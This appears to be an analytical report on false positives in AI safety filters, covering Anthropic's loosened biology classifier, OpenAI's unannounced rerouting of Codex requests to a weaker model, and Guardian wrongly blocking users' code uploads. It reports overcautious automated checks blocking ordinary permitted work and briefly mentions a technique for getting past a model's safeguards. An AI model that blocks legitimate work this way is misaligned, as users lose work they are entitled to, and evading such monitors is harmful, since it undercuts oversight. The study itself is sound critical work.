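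Anthropic has introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

### What the 85% measures

Anthropic said the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. A fallback can be correct or wrongful, so wrongful blocks may have fallen by a different percentage. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks on a set of biology requests and the new one produced 150. These invented cases all fit:

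| Correct blocks, before and after | Wrongful blocks, before and after | Fall in wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 980 and 130 | 87% |
| 100 and 100 | 900 and 50 | 94% |
| 200 and 100 | 800 and 50 | 94% |

In the last row, the new filter lets through half of the requests it should stop. Wrongful blocks fall by the same percentage as in the row above, so users who complain about over-blocking would be equally pleased with both filters.

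If the new filter still stopped everything it was supposed to stop, at most 150 of the original 1,000 fallbacks could have been correct, so at least 85% of the old filter's biology fallbacks in the test would have been wrongful. But Anthropic claims only that the new filter would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, so the wrongful share could be lower.

Anthropic published no rate of missed harm with the update for either the old filter or the new one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from greater leniency. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that more requests within the safety margin get through.

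News coverage can make it harder to notice the difference between a cut in blocks and a cut in false positives. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, summarises the update as an 85% cut in biology blocks "to curb false positives", which a reader could easily take to mean that Anthropic had removed 85% of the false positives.

The remaining blocks also became less of a problem for users, for a reason unrelated to the classifier. At launch, blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. A student whose question the filter still blocked might therefore have received a better answer than in June.

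### How Codex users discovered the switch to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex coding tool, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took precautions because it couldn't rule it out. When automated monitors detected signs of suspicious activity, they could send a user's requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity.

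On February 12, a paying Codex user who had been using the new GPT-5.3-Codex model since the morning noticed that it suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) reproduces the log entry.

The log was important because slowness has many possible causes. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and blamed launch-day demand, but this was a guess. Without a log, neither user could have known whether a safety filter was involved.

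One participant in the forum thread posted what appears to be OpenAI's explanation. According to the post, cybersecurity checks caused the rerouting, users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI promised notices in every version of Codex. Some users elsewhere blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged people and said OpenAI had since fixed it. Neither explanation included the number of affected users.

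Which explanation is right matters to users because fixing a bug restores access for everyone, while an identity check restores it only for people who are willing and able to complete one. Verification also didn't reliably solve the problem. The user who had posted the log later reported being rerouted again after OpenAI had verified their identity.

### Complaints from April to July

By the end of April, Codex was notifying users when it rerouted a request, as Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers. People were still reporting false flags on GitHub. The flagged work included routine changes to a user interface, an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a video downloader that used the developer's own browser cookies.

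Someone from OpenAI thanked one of these users and wrote that the report "will help us tune our classifier". Anthropic had used nearly the same words in June. The reply doesn't show what happened to the report afterwards. Vaughan lists features that may set off the filter, such as code for logging in or handling network traffic, but only OpenAI could check these guesses against the filter's scores.

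In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counts at least ten substantial GitHub issues about false positives between April and July, covering system administration, internal documentation and defensive security work. In one case, the user reported that false flags had also blocked verification for OpenAI's trusted access programme, which is the official remedy for wrongful blocks.

OpenAI had a separate problem with Guardian, a component that reviews the actions Codex proposes. On July 9, OpenAI changed Guardian's written instructions in version 0.144.0 of Codex. According to Vaughan, Guardian then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to users' own private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the earlier instructions on July 13.

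A small set of everyday tasks, including an upload to a private repository, would probably have caught this fault before release. Vaughan argues that regression tests cannot guarantee that new instructions will always be an improvement, but such a guarantee is a very high standard.

### Visible checks with GPT-5.6

OpenAI handled doubtful requests differently with GPT-5.6. In June, it said Codex would tell users when an additional safety check was running. They could wait for the check to finish or, if the option appeared, retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control wouldn't switch models without telling the user.

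This addressed the main complaint from February, because users now decided whether to accept a weaker model. The complaints may have influenced the design, but OpenAI didn't say they did.

The account-level checks could still inconvenience people when they made unrelated requests, because OpenAI planned to share an account's status between Codex and ChatGPT. A developer whose login code had repeatedly triggered the filter might then have waited longer for a recipe from ChatGPT.

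By late July, the checks also covered ChatGPT, and OpenAI had removed the passages about the faster model and silent switching from its help page. The removal doesn't prove that either had changed, but users could no longer find the promise there.

On August 5, Codex changed again, with new default settings for how models with strong cybersecurity abilities get approval for their actions (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*). Changing these defaults doesn't retrain the classifier, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce false flags. Later that month, sergeykomlev, the developer who had appealed a cyber-abuse warning, found several forum discussions from people who believed OpenAI had wrongly flagged their ordinary development work.

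Users found another unexplained change of model in August. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user reports selecting GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but getting answers from GPT-5.5 mini. The app still showed Sol as the model, but the message's metadata listed GPT-5.5 mini. OpenAI replied that it was investigating.

Nothing in the discussion links this to a safety filter, and the user had never seen it happen in Codex. But it makes complaints about rerouting harder to interpret as evidence, because someone who had read about the February case might report a wrongful block when the cause was an unrelated fault.

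In late November, OpenAI still warned API customers that its cybersecurity safeguards might occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work because it was calibrating them. By then it had classified GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the more dangerous level. Calibration may never be complete while models keep improving, because a malicious request that the safeguards miss can do more harm when the model is more capable. A threshold that suited GPT-5.3-Codex could be too lenient for GPT-6 Cyber.

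### What the reports added to internal testing

The most useful complaints concerned things that users hadn't typed. Famulare's "hello" went to the filter along with material that Claude Code adds automatically. The blocked security review began with the model's own suggestion, and the blocked uploads were actions Codex had proposed. A company that tested its filters only on typed questions would have missed all of these.

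Internal tests probably missed these faults, since OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen to stop people from uploading their own code, and it abandoned the change within days. This isn't certain, because a company can find a fault and release the product anyway.

The February log proved that GPT-5.2 had answered, which many users had no way to establish. It couldn't show whether the monitor had made a mistake, a bug had flagged the account, or something in the user's work had looked suspicious. OpenAI needed its own records to find out which.

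Fable 5's hidden safeguard was even harder for users to detect. Codex users could discover the switch themselves by reading the logs, but Fable 5's users knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had described it in the system card. Without that description, Anthropic might have received no complaints, however many harmless requests the safeguard had affected.

### How long the corrections took

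The companies responded to some problems within days and to others only after weeks or months.

| Problem | Starting point | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Launch, June 9 | Promise to make it visible, June 10 | 1 day |
| Guardian blocking code uploads | Update, July 9 | Earlier instructions restored, July 13 | 4 days |
| Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls, June 12 | Model returned with a new classifier, July 1 | 19 days |
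| Fable 5's broad biology filter | Launch, June 9 | Retrained classifier, August 7 | 59 days |
| Codex rerouting without notice | User's log, February 12 | Notices in place by April 30 | At most 77 days |

The differences have a lot to do with how much work each change took. Anthropic could promise to reveal a safeguard as soon as its managers agreed, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version of Guardian's instructions. Neither change required collecting new training data. Fable 5's biology filter had been broad from the start, so Anthropic had no better version to go back to.

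The two Fable 5 classifiers are harder to compare. Anthropic took about a third as long to block Amazon's technique as to loosen the biology filter, but the cybersecurity classifier had to stop one specific technique, while the biology classifier had to recognise harmless questions across a whole science. Anthropic also had a strong reason to block the technique quickly, because it couldn't offer Fable 5 to anyone until the government lifted the controls.

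Users could encounter the original biology filter on only about 40 of the 59 days, because the model was unavailable for 19 of them.

There is no comparable figure for the "hello" fault. Anthropic didn't mention the fault when it announced the redeployment of Fable 5 or the August update, so Famulare and others could only find out whether it was gone by trying again.

### Public protest and official channels

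Protest achieved the most against the hidden safeguard, where the official channel couldn't work. That safeguard was also unusually easy to protest, because anyone could read the disputed passage in the system card and object to the secrecy without a sample of blocked requests or an expert's opinion on each one. A similar protest couldn't have made the biology classifier accurate in a day.

User protest is less clearly responsible for the biology update. Anthropic had promised at the model's launch, before users could object, that it would narrow the filter. On June 10, after the first complaints, the company told *The Register* that it was working to reduce false positives in biological research. The bad publicity may have made that work a higher priority, but the August update could have come out on the same day without it.

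With Codex, the two routes overlap because GitHub is a public forum where OpenAI's developers also read and reply to reports. A complaint posted there can help an engineer find a fault, let other users add their own cases and attract a journalist. If a correction follows, an outsider can't tell which of these led to it.

The Amazon researchers' report had a larger effect on Fable 5 than either protest or thousands of thumbs-down clicks. It concerned the filter's failure to block harmful requests, rather than wrongful blocks, and it reached a government that could take the model away from its users. Within three weeks, Anthropic had made the cybersecurity filter stricter, which hurt programmers who had been asking for fewer blocks.

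Private reports may have contributed a great deal to smaller, unannounced corrections. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing how many of the new exemptions in its biology rules came from user reports, how many from expert comments and how many from its own records of blocked requests.
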